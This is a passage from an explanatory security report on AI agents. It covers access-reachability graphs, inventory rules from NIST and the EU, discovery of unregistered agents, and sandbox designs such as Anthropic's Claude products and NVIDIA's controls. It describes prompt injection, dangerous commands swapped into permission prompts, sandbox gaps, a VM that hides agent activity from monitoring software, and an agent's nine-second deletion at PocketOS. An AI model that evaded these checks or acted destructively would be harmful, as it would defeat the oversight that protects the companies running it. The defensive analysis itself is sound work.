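Even with every field filled in, a list may not show everything an agent can reach, because some connections run through several entries. The coding agent's entry lists the package mirror, the mirror's entry, written by another team, lists the release server, and the server's entry lists a publishing key. Software can follow this chain if each connection field holds the identifiers of other entries, but not if it holds a description such as "internal build systems". With identifiers, the list becomes a graph, with entries as its nodes and connections as its arrows.

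The invoicing company from the earlier example still has its package mirror, and its coding agent now has a tool server that looks up support tickets. As before, an arrow means that control of the first system gives access to the second.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Package mirror | The firewall permits downloads |
| Coding agent | Code repository | The agent has a key that can write to one branch |
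| Coding agent | Ticket server | The harness offers it as a tool |
| Package mirror | Release server | The release server runs packages that it downloads from the mirror |
| Code repository | Release server | The release server builds new code once a person has approved it |
| Ticket server | Customer database | The ticket server has its own key, which can only read |
| Release server | Publishing key | The key is on the server's disk |
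| Publishing key | Download site | The key can replace the program that customers download |

To find the agent's reach, start at the agent and add everything one arrow away. Then add everything one arrow away from those systems, and continue until a round adds nothing new. If *N*(*S*) is the set of systems one arrow away from any member of *S*, the procedure is:

*R*₁ = *N*({agent}), and *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ *N*(*R*ₖ)

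The direct reach, *R*₁, consists of the mirror, the repository and the ticket server. Round two adds the release server and the customer database, round three the publishing key, and round four the download site. Round five adds nothing, so the transitive reach is seven systems, of which the agent's own entry lists three.

The arrow from the mirror to the release server is easy to miss because the release server opens that connection to download packages. A diagram of which machines may open connections to which others would show the arrow pointing the other way. The mirror can still reach the release server, because the release server runs what the mirror sends. A firewall rule that blocks all incoming connections to the release server would not remove this arrow.

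The graph also shows how much a safeguard achieves. The release server builds the agent's code only after a person approves it. If the company deletes the arrow for that step and repeats the search, the agent still reaches all seven systems, because the route through the mirror needs no approval. Now suppose the release server accepts only packages whose digital fingerprints match an approved list, which the company keeps somewhere the mirror can't change. As long as that check works, the arrow from the mirror disappears, and the agent can reach only four systems without human approval: the mirror, the repository, the ticket server and the customer database.

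Arrows need labels because they represent different powers. The ticket server can only read the customer database, so an agent that took over the server could leak customers' records but not alter them. The path ends there unless the database contains a password for another system, as the file at PocketOS did. A search that ignores labels will overstate what an agent can do, which is acceptable for a worst-case estimate but doesn't help decide what to fix first.

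If somebody steals the publishing key, the company can follow the same graph's arrows backwards from the key to find the places to investigate: the release server, the mirror, the repository and the coding agent.

The drawback is that the graph is hard to keep up to date. A company with *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows between them, or 39,800 for 200 systems. Most don't exist, but nobody can check that many by hand, so software has to collect the real ones from firewalls, identity systems and harness settings. Each arrow, and each confirmed absence of one, should carry the date it was last checked. Otherwise a missing arrow could mean either that the company blocked the connection or that nobody checked.

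### What NIST asks for

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary set of outcomes for managing security risk. Under its asset management outcomes, organisations maintain inventories of hardware, software, systems, services (including those from suppliers) and designated types of data. They also maintain representations of authorised network communication and data flows, and manage all these assets throughout their life cycles. The wording is not specific to AI, but the outcomes already cover agents because agents are software.

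Megas and colleagues apply the framework to AI in three columns: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the cyber defence column recommends that inventories include accelerators, as well as AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. For securing AI systems in general, the draft says that standard practices apply. The draft therefore does not tell every company to list its agents and their permissions, although the recommendation would make as much sense for a coding agent as for one used in cyber defence.

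In the column on securing AI, the draft gives the map of network flows a higher priority than the software inventory. It suggests sorting traffic into four groups by source: people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, AI tools, and anything outside the organisation. This fits the case for a graph, but a map of network traffic leaves out arrows that depend on credentials, such as the one from the publishing key to the download site.

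The profile is an initial preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for super intelligence). After three working sessions in April and May, its NIST page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Even a final version would be voluntary guidance for companies.

### What the EU asks for

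The European Union's binding rule is broader and vaguer. The AI Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* also lists "cybersecurity protections" but doesn't specify a registry.

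The registry comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter. The chapter's security appendix sets the objective of accountability over all stored copies of a model's parameters, to be achieved through "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store them. This provision covers only unreleased parameters. The neighbouring provisions call for alerts when somebody copies parameters to an unmanaged device, and for a check at least every six months of which people and software may access them.

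*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary and as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A signatory may replace the registry with another measure that meets the same objective, if it justifies the change in its report to the EU's AI Office. So the law requires adequate security, and the registry is one accepted way to help show it. That distinction has mattered more since the Commission's enforcement began, on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

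The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The invoicing company isn't one of them, and the registry provision doesn't cover agents, tools or the credentials agents use. Ansari points out that the compute thresholds in current law cover training but not inference, which means running a trained model. He discusses a proposal for cloud providers to keep records for regulators, but thinks it is harder to apply to inference, where programs generate huge numbers of small requests, than to a few long training jobs.

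Six months is also a long time between checks for an agent's permissions, which can change from one task to the next. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes registries for governments to use, would likewise have developers confirm their entries twice a year. That interval may suit the fields it records, which include a model's size, training compute, training data and general architecture, because these change slowly.

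### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable record of the components in a product. The two main formats in work on AI are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. A company can use either to exchange inventory data with its suppliers and customers.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard covering hardware and software components, services, dependencies and machine-learning models. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It plans for the new version to describe threats to a system and what the system does with data.

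Suriyawongkul, Bennet and colleagues (2025) recount how volunteers extended SPDX, an international standard since 2021, to cover AI. The resulting profile documents an AI system's software components and dependencies. The next version, SPDX 3.1, is closer to the graph above. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) describes it as a "knowledge graph" with 76 types of relationship, up from 59, and new profiles for services, hardware and operations. But SPDX released it in January 2026 only as a test candidate whose features may still change, and its news list showed no final release in August.

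Neither format requires anyone to produce a bill, but a buyer can demand one in a contract. A bill also can't replace the deployer's own graph, because the deployer has to record what access it gives the agent. Two companies that install the same coding agent could receive identical bills from its maker, even if one gives the agent a read-only key and the other gives it the key to the customer database.

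### The inventory as a map for attackers

A complete inventory would also be useful to a thief, because it shows where every copy of the weights is and what each key gives access to. If it is recorded as a graph, it also shows the shortest route from the coding agent to the download site.

An intruder can discover much of this without the inventory, but exploring a network takes time and causes failed connections that defenders may notice. Stealing the graph avoids both, so a central inventory does add a risk. But a company without one isn't necessarily safer, because its defenders would have to explore their own network during an attack, without knowing which keys to revoke or which of the agent's connections to cut.

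A better response is to limit what a stolen copy reveals. Entries for credentials should identify the secret without containing it, so that a thief who learns that a publishing key exists still can't publish with it. The company can keep the locations of valuable weights in a separate registry with fewer readers. Most staff don't need to see the whole graph. A developer can ask whether an agent reaches the customer database and get a yes or no, but the system should limit and log such questions, because someone who asked enough of them could reconstruct the graph. Agents should have no access to the inventory by default, since a prompt injection could make an agent leak its contents.

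Tampering with the inventory could do more damage than stealing it. If a company blocks unregistered agents at its boundaries, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise, anyone who can edit the inventory can register an agent of their own and get it admitted. The inventory is then a shared service, and its graph needs to include the inventory itself, linked to every boundary that relies on it. Requiring two people to approve changes would help, as would keeping an offline copy to compare with the live one. Staff could also use the offline copy if an attack took the network down, but the company would have to protect that copy too.

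## Finding the machines, models and agents that the inventory misses

An inventory protected from theft and tampering is still incomplete if somebody starts an agent without registering it. The entries that teams submit make up the declared inventory. A company can check them against a discovered inventory, which it compiles from the traces that machines and agents leave in logs, storage and bills.

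Anything that appears only in the discovered inventory may be an unregistered agent. An entry that appears only in the declared inventory may describe an agent that somebody has switched off or that the discovery tools can't detect. Comparing the two inventories is only useful if they come from different sources. Microsoft's inventory dashboard, for example, takes its details about agents from a registry, so a match between the dashboard and the registry on those details is no evidence that either is right.

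### What each source shows

The sources below include job schedulers, which are programs that assign work to the machines in a cluster, and identity providers, which are services that handle employees' sign-ins.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account listings | Machines, storage and AI services in the company's own accounts | Accounts that employees opened themselves; what runs inside each machine |
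| Job-scheduler logs | Who ran which job, on how many accelerators and for how long | Programs that somebody started directly on a machine |
| Accelerator and power readings | That chips are working, whoever started the work | The program and its purpose; work on outside machines |
| Network flows | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent | Models that run locally; laptops on other networks; the program behind a connection |
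| Identity-provider logs | Sign-ins with company accounts, and outside apps that employees connected to them | Personal accounts; keys that work without a sign-in |
| Scans of employees' computers | Installed tools, settings files and running programs | Personal devices; virtual machines; scripts that run between scans |
| Storage scans for weight files | Large files in formats that models use, or with known fingerprints | Encrypted or repackaged copies; disks outside the scan |
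| Vendor bills | Paid services, including forgotten accounts | Free services; personal payments; AI inside other products |

Suppose a developer at the invoicing company writes a forty-line script that sends support tickets to a vendor's model and runs the commands that come back. The script is an agent, but it uses none of the company's accelerators and stores no weights, so job logs, power readings and storage scans won't reveal it. It has no installer either, so it won't appear in a list of installed software.

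Network logs will show an encrypted connection to the vendor. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that the logs don't show which program opened it, so an approved tool that uses the same vendor looks identical. If the script goes through a reseller, the logs may show only an unfamiliar name. Security products match names against a catalogue, so they can't identify a service that isn't listed, even when the catalogue has more than 31,000 applications.

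Traffic patterns give some further clues. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the encrypted traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing methods that use only features such as packet size, direction and timing. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that called every run harmless would also score 90%. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. The best method for recognising which of five kinds of task an agent was doing was right 73% of the time. The researchers hid the destination addresses from the methods, so a security team that can see those addresses may do better.

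Scanning the developer's laptop looks more promising, since the script has to run there. But plenty of ordinary software holds a connection to the internet and also runs shell commands, so a rule that flags any program doing both can produce false alarms. Canale and Soulis tested two versions of this rule on a Windows workstation, with 12 agents they had written and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which did exactly what one of the agents did but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Both versions flagged all three twins and a routine package installation.

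Their own detector also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught every agent in at least three of five runs. They acknowledge that the test favored the detector, because they had used some of the same cases to correct it and scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

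Scans like these can miss an agent that connects to its model only intermittently. In the tests, 15 of 40 scans at random moments found one such agent. If scans were independent and the agent kept working, at least one of five would find it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.625⁵). But when the scans and the agent both ran on regular schedules, the scans could repeatedly fall between the agent's connections, and in one set of five runs they missed it every time. A company should therefore vary its scan times, or log new programs and connections continuously, which takes more storage and processing.

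A company can also scan its own addresses from the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole internet for Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach an exposed copy may be able to use or delete its models. Daily scans over a year found 152,137 addresses, including 16,059 on the last day of scanning, in February 2026. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and a monthly scan would miss nearly all of those. The totals count addresses rather than organisations, and a server that changes address is counted again. They also don't show whether the owners knew about their servers.

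Storage scans are the main way to find copies of weights that nobody is running. A fingerprint computed from a file's contents identifies an exact copy under any name, but a fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, so the scan must also look for large files in the usual formats for weights. The scan is worth repeating after a model has supposedly been deleted. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found a checkpoint days after a reported shutdown.

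### Accounting for accelerator hours

Accelerators differ from agents in that a company usually knows how many it owns. It can therefore compare the hours available with the hours its records explain. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 1,000 × 24 = 24,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose the scheduler's jobs account for 22,300 hours, and readings from the chips show another 1,200 hours in which no job held them and they sat idle. Then:

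24,000 − 22,300 − 1,200 = 500 hours unexplained

The 500 missing accelerator-hours equal about 21 accelerators running all day (500 ÷ 24 ≈ 20.8), which could be a sizeable unregistered experiment. They could equally be 500 accelerators for one hour, or half an hour on every accelerator while the cluster restarted after maintenance. Readings for each machine would distinguish these cases. If the missing hours all fall on the same three machines, somebody should look at what those machines are running.

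The calculation is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts two large numbers from a third. If the scheduler's log understates job time by 2.2%, that error alone accounts for the whole 500-hour gap. The company should therefore measure the gap on ordinary days and investigate changes from that level.

A gap of zero wouldn't prove that all the work was authorised. The scheduler records how long a job held its accelerators, so an engineer could run something else inside an approved job without increasing the gap. The 24,000 could also be too low if a team bought 50 accelerators and never listed them. Power readings for the building help detect unlisted accelerators, since they still draw electricity. Neither the gap nor the power readings will reveal the developer's script, because its model runs on the vendor's accelerators.

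### Estimating how many agents nobody has found

A company has no fixed total of agents from which to subtract the number in its inventory, but it can estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Suppose 120 agents are registered, 90 appear in network logs, and 72 appear in both. The company then knows of 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different agents.

To estimate the rest, take the 90 agents in the network logs as a sample. Of these, 72 are registered, which is 80%. If 80% of all the company's agents are registered, and the registered ones number 120, the total is 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150. In general, with lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ agents and *m* in both:

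*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150

So about 12 agents are missing from both lists. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be from roughly 140 to 160 agents. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that the lists are independent, so that a registered agent is no more or less likely than an unregistered one to appear in the network logs. This assumption is often false. Suppose the company really has 200 agents, and 50 of them run local models on laptops whose owners never registered them. Neither list can include those 50. The other 150 produce the same three numbers as before, so the estimate is still 150, and the company believes that 12 agents are missing when 62 are. The formula always leaves out agents that neither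 list can include, and its result doesn't show that they are missing.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If an agent has one name in the register and another in the logs, staff may fail to match the two. Missing 6 of the 72 matches would raise the estimate to 164. The estimate also rises if registered agents use an approved gateway whose traffic the network team doesn't log.

A third source with different blind spots can partly test the estimate. If the estimate of 150 agents is right, the company already knows about 92% of them (138 ÷ 150). If a scan of laptops then finds 20 agents, about 18 should already be on at least one of the two original lists. If only 12 are, those lists probably share a blind spot, and the estimate is too low.

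### How much AI use goes unregistered

Public auditors provide the most careful evidence on incomplete inventories, though they count all uses of AI, most of which are probably not agents. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory, which had 126 active entries in June 2025. Forty-three of the uses began before the IRS first published an inventory in August 2022 but did not appear in its internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats took 31 months to appear.

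GAO also found tools missing from the inventory. One was the identity-checking service that the IRS buys from ID.me. The responsible officials didn't know that it used AI. Others helped criminal investigators gather information online. Staff in the investigators' unit hadn't realised that the rules covered tools from contractors, and they worried about revealing sensitive work. For sensitive tools, GAO suggests a brief entry in the main inventory, with the details in a separate one.

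The IRS could have found some of these tools through its contracts, but it had not searched thousands of contracting documents. Keyword searches can miss AI tools, because a contract often describes the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. Some of the delays occurred because federal guidance kept changing what a complete inventory had to include. For instance, it required agencies to list every regression model in 2023 and dropped that requirement in 2024.

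Auditors elsewhere have found similar problems. The auditor of New South Wales, Australia, examined AI use at ten state agencies. All ten keep a register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*, adds that many agencies didn't track AI costs centrally, which makes bills less useful for finding unregistered AI. In the United States, the Small Business Administration published none of its required inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

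Surveys suggest that employees deliberately hide much of their AI use. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes the largest, in which university researchers working with the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Canale and Soulis cite the study's findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Most of this was probably chatbot use, which an inventory of agents wouldn't need to list. A November 2025 survey for the security company BlackFog is more relevant. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports that about half of the survey's 2,000 respondents in the UK and US had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval.

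The figures on agents come from a weaker source. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations had discovered an unknown agent or automated workflow in the past year, while 68% claimed high visibility into their agents. Token Security, a security company, sponsored the survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026).

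Since 68% of respondents claimed high visibility and 82% found an unknown agent, at least half must have done both (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). The alliance takes this as a sign of overconfidence, but companies that search well will also find more unknown agents. A single forgotten workflow is also enough to put a company in the 82%, so we can't learn much from the survey about how many agents a typical inventory misses.

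The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* adds that only 21% of the organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. This matters more if agents create further tools. Canale and Soulis model it with an equation, which in simplified form is:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d* + *r*)*X*ₜ + *a*

Here *X* is the number of unapproved tools per employee, *d* is the share that disappears each month, *r* is the rate at which existing tools create new ones without a person, and *a* is the number that people and their agents add each month. In Canale and Soulis's illustrative example, *r* is 0.10 and *a* eventually reaches 0.5. If the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the number grows without limit, but if it retires 15%, the number settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 per employee. The model shows why finding and retiring old agents could matter so much, but it is not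 a forecast, because Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *r*.

### Refusing access to anything unlisted

A company can require registration before work can run, a condition the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for network access and keys. The cluster's scheduler can reject any job without an inventory number, and the company's cloud accounts can block any new machine without one. The identity system can issue keys only to listed agents and make each key expire when the agent's entry does. The firewall can block access to model vendors' addresses from everything except a gateway, an internal server that forwards requests only from listed agents.

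These controls cover different cases. The developer's script needs no accelerators from the company, so the scheduler can't stop it, but the gateway can. If the developer switches to a small model on the laptop, the script no longer needs the gateway, but it still needs a credential to read the support tickets.

The last control has a serious gap, because an agent on a laptop usually runs with its user's permissions. The script can use the developer's session, and the ticket system will then record its activity as the developer's. Someone could also give the script the inventory number of a registered agent. Discovery is therefore still necessary, although enforcement should leave fewer agents to find.

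Researchers bear most of the burden. A researcher who tests 40 versions of an agent in a day and spends six minutes registering each one loses four hours. The company can avoid most of this delay by treating the versions like sub-agents, with one entry for the whole experiment and a log that the harness keeps. Other delays are harder to remove. A researcher who wants to try a new tool on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for approval. If the registry fails, every agent that depends on it may stop.

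Requiring less information would be faster, but the inventory may be poor. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS team suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, contacts and a business unit. Its officials preferred a partial entry to none. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter of all uses had no stated benefit. A reasonable compromise is to require only a short entry for access to a sandbox with no company data, and a full entry before an agent can access customers' records.

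Canale and Soulis argue against starting with blocking, because they think it pushes people towards less visible channels. Their detector instead shows the user a notice about company policy, which the user has to acknowledge. Their tests measured only how well the detector finds agents, so they don't show whether the notices change anyone's behaviour. The worry about blocking is plausible, though, because 63% of the respondents in BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI tools without oversight if their employer offered no approved option. A company that provides approved tools and quick registration before it starts blocking gives people less reason to work around the rules.

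### Copies that other people hold

All of these methods work only on systems the organisation controls. The invoicing company can find the three stored copies of its email-sorting model, but not a copy that a former engineer took home.

The problem is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can list its own copies and perhaps count downloads, but people can copy the files again without telling anyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes ways for developers to restrict or shut down a dangerous model after release. It states that these proposals apply only where somebody upstream still controls access, and describes such restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models.

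A free, public fix may not reach copies that other people run. For five known security flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues counted the exposed addresses running versions from before each fix. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses upgraded in place. Exposed servers became safer on average over the year, mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer versions.

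## Isolating the machine on which an agent's code runs

On machines it controls, a company can choose how strongly to isolate an agent's code from the rest of the computer. This matters as soon as the bug-fixing agent runs the invoicing program's tests, because the tests may also run a package written by a stranger. That package could try to read other files on the machine or take control of it.

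To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel checks the program's permissions before doing the work. Isolation removes some of the permissions that an agent would otherwise get from its user, but a flaw in the kernel may let a program bypass permissions altogether. Stronger designs therefore give the agent's code less contact with the kernel of the host, the computer that the isolated environment runs on.

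### From a restricted process to a separate computer

The lightest design runs an ordinary process under extra rules, such as "write only in this folder", and the kernel blocks any system call that breaks them. The rules also apply to any program the process starts. The Seatbelt framework enforces such rules on macOS, and the bubblewrap tool does a similar job on Linux.

Pirch and colleagues identify namespaces and control groups as the two Linux features that containers are built on. Namespaces give a container's processes their own process list, network and file layout, and control groups limit their memory and processor time. System calls from inside the container still go to the host's kernel.

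gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and answers most system calls itself, so the agent's code can reach much less of the real kernel. An attacker who takes over gVisor usually still has to break through the host's restrictions on gVisor.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's own kernel gains control of only that virtual machine. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. A full virtual machine has many emulated devices, and the code that emulates each one may contain mistakes. A microVM, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has only a few, which leaves less code to attack and helps it start faster.

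The strongest option is to run the agent's code on its own physical computer. The code then shares no kernel or hypervisor with other work, though it usually still shares a network and a management system that can restart machines or reinstall their software.

| Boundary | Still shared with other work | What one flaw there could expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The whole computer | Almost no start-up time or memory, but the rules need upkeep |
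| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Short start-up; somebody has to build and update the container's contents |
| User-space kernel | A small part of the host's kernel | The host, usually only in combination with a flaw in the user-space kernel | Slower system calls; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | The hypervisor, the processor and any shared folders | The host and its other virtual machines | Memory for another operating system; a longer start, especially for a full virtual machine |
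| Separate hardware | The network and management systems | Whatever those systems control | A whole computer, often idle, which staff must wipe between uses |

The order isn't strict. A container with no filter on its system calls may expose more of the kernel than a tightly restricted process does, although it usually hides more of the host's files.

Start-up time adds little delay to a 20-minute task if the whole task runs in one sandbox. The delivery company DoorDash runs coding agents in Firecracker microVMs. According to a bookmarking site's summary of Leela Kumili's article on the platform, it meets a target of having 95% of them ready in under 5 seconds, including the time to copy the repository, install build tools and set up the harness. But one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and at 5 seconds each, starting a new microVM for each of 300 calls would add 25 minutes. Using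 one microVM per task avoids that delay, but a stranger's package then runs on the same machine as the agent's later commands.

Maintenance may be the larger drawback. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three products. They have different boundaries because they do different work for different people.

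In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so the container protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps customers apart. The drawback is that Claude can't access the user's disk or keep files between sessions.

Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it needs access to files, the shell and often the network. At launch, Claude could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because developers can read shell commands. Within weeks, it saw users become less attentive to the requests, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

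The third product, Cowork, does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so the boundary can't depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user chose. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

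Only two of the six main mechanisms that isolate Cowork would still work if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, because those two work from outside its kernel. The virtual machine also failed to prevent a leak of files through a web address that Cowork was allowed to contact. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, isolation doesn't change what is sent to the model, so the model's provider still receives the files Claude reads.

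### What approvals and sandboxes achieve

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

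The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. But in real use, the approval rate has reached 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Perhaps people think harder about questions that come up less often, though a plan may also be easier to disagree with than a command.

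Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result because auto mode is its product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, which uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. A command can write inside the project's folder but not elsewhere, and its network traffic must pass through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the destination. Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt.

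Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks or accidents the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts may still improve safety if people read each one more carefully, which would fit the testers' results, but the 84% figure isn't evidence that they do.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) have the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

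Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code. Three of these flaws let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, because Claude Code processed material from the project too early. It now waits for the user's agreement before processing that material.

### Running the harness inside or outside the virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran the harness inside the virtual machine along with the code. This had a security advantage because no outside process could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

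But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now reply when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic says moving the harness outside the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of the code inside it. The move also means that a malicious package can no longer tamper with the harness just by taking over the virtual machine. However, a flaw in how the harness handles web pages and tool results, which strangers may have written, could now give an attacker access to the user's account on the host.

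Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to communicate with databases on the host. Anthropic now treats them like other user-installed software, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine won't contain a faulty MCP server, so strengthening it does little to limit what an agent can do through one.

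Other agents have similar gaps. Pirch and colleagues compared four open-source agents and found that three had only partial sandboxing. One of the three, IronClaw, confines tools that it calls directly but not those it calls through an MCP server. The fourth agent, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most of these gaps.

### How isolation hides the agent from security staff

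Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept EDR out, so all of Cowork's activity appeared as one hypervisor process.

Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a log arrived an hour after a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, administrators could use it to work out what happened, but it would be too late to stop the deletion.

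A company could install a monitor inside the virtual machine, but code that gained full control there might switch it off. The company could also monitor from outside by recording the harness's tool calls, changes to the shared folder and outgoing traffic. That would be harder to tamper with, but it might not show which program inside the virtual machine was responsible. A company whose rules require live monitoring of every computer may prefer a weaker sandbox that its existing software can inspect.

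### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out what the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking AI systems, would require of a coding agent. The main threat it considers is indirect prompt injection. Three controls are mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations, so that the agent can't send data to an attacker or give one remote access.
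- Block writing outside the workspace, because a computer runs some of the files elsewhere automatically.
- Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, because these files can start programs outside the sandbox.

The user can approve some exceptions to the first two controls. For the third, NVIDIA wants no approval button at all, and anyone who needs to change such a file has to edit it by hand. It also recommends six further controls:

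- Block reading outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts, including hooks and MCP servers.
- Use a virtual machine, so that the agent doesn't share the host's kernel.
- Ask again each time an action would break the isolation, instead of remembering one approval.
- Supply secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent.
- Manage the sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't build up in it.

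NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits because a harness can check only the command it is about to run. If the harness permits the test runner but forbids a file-copying program, the test runner can still start the copying program without the harness checking it. A kernel rule against writing outside the workspace applies to both programs.

Asking for approval every time could bring back approval fatigue, so NVIDIA sorts actions into tiers to keep these requests rare. The company permanently forbids access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override this. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and a few listed exceptions are allowed elsewhere. All other actions need approval.

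The split between mandatory and recommended controls is based on the red team's experience, and a company might reasonably classify some controls differently. For example, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project, and NVIDIA only recommends blocking this. If those files include passwords for other systems, the network rule is the main control stopping the agent from leaking them.

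### Grading a sandbox

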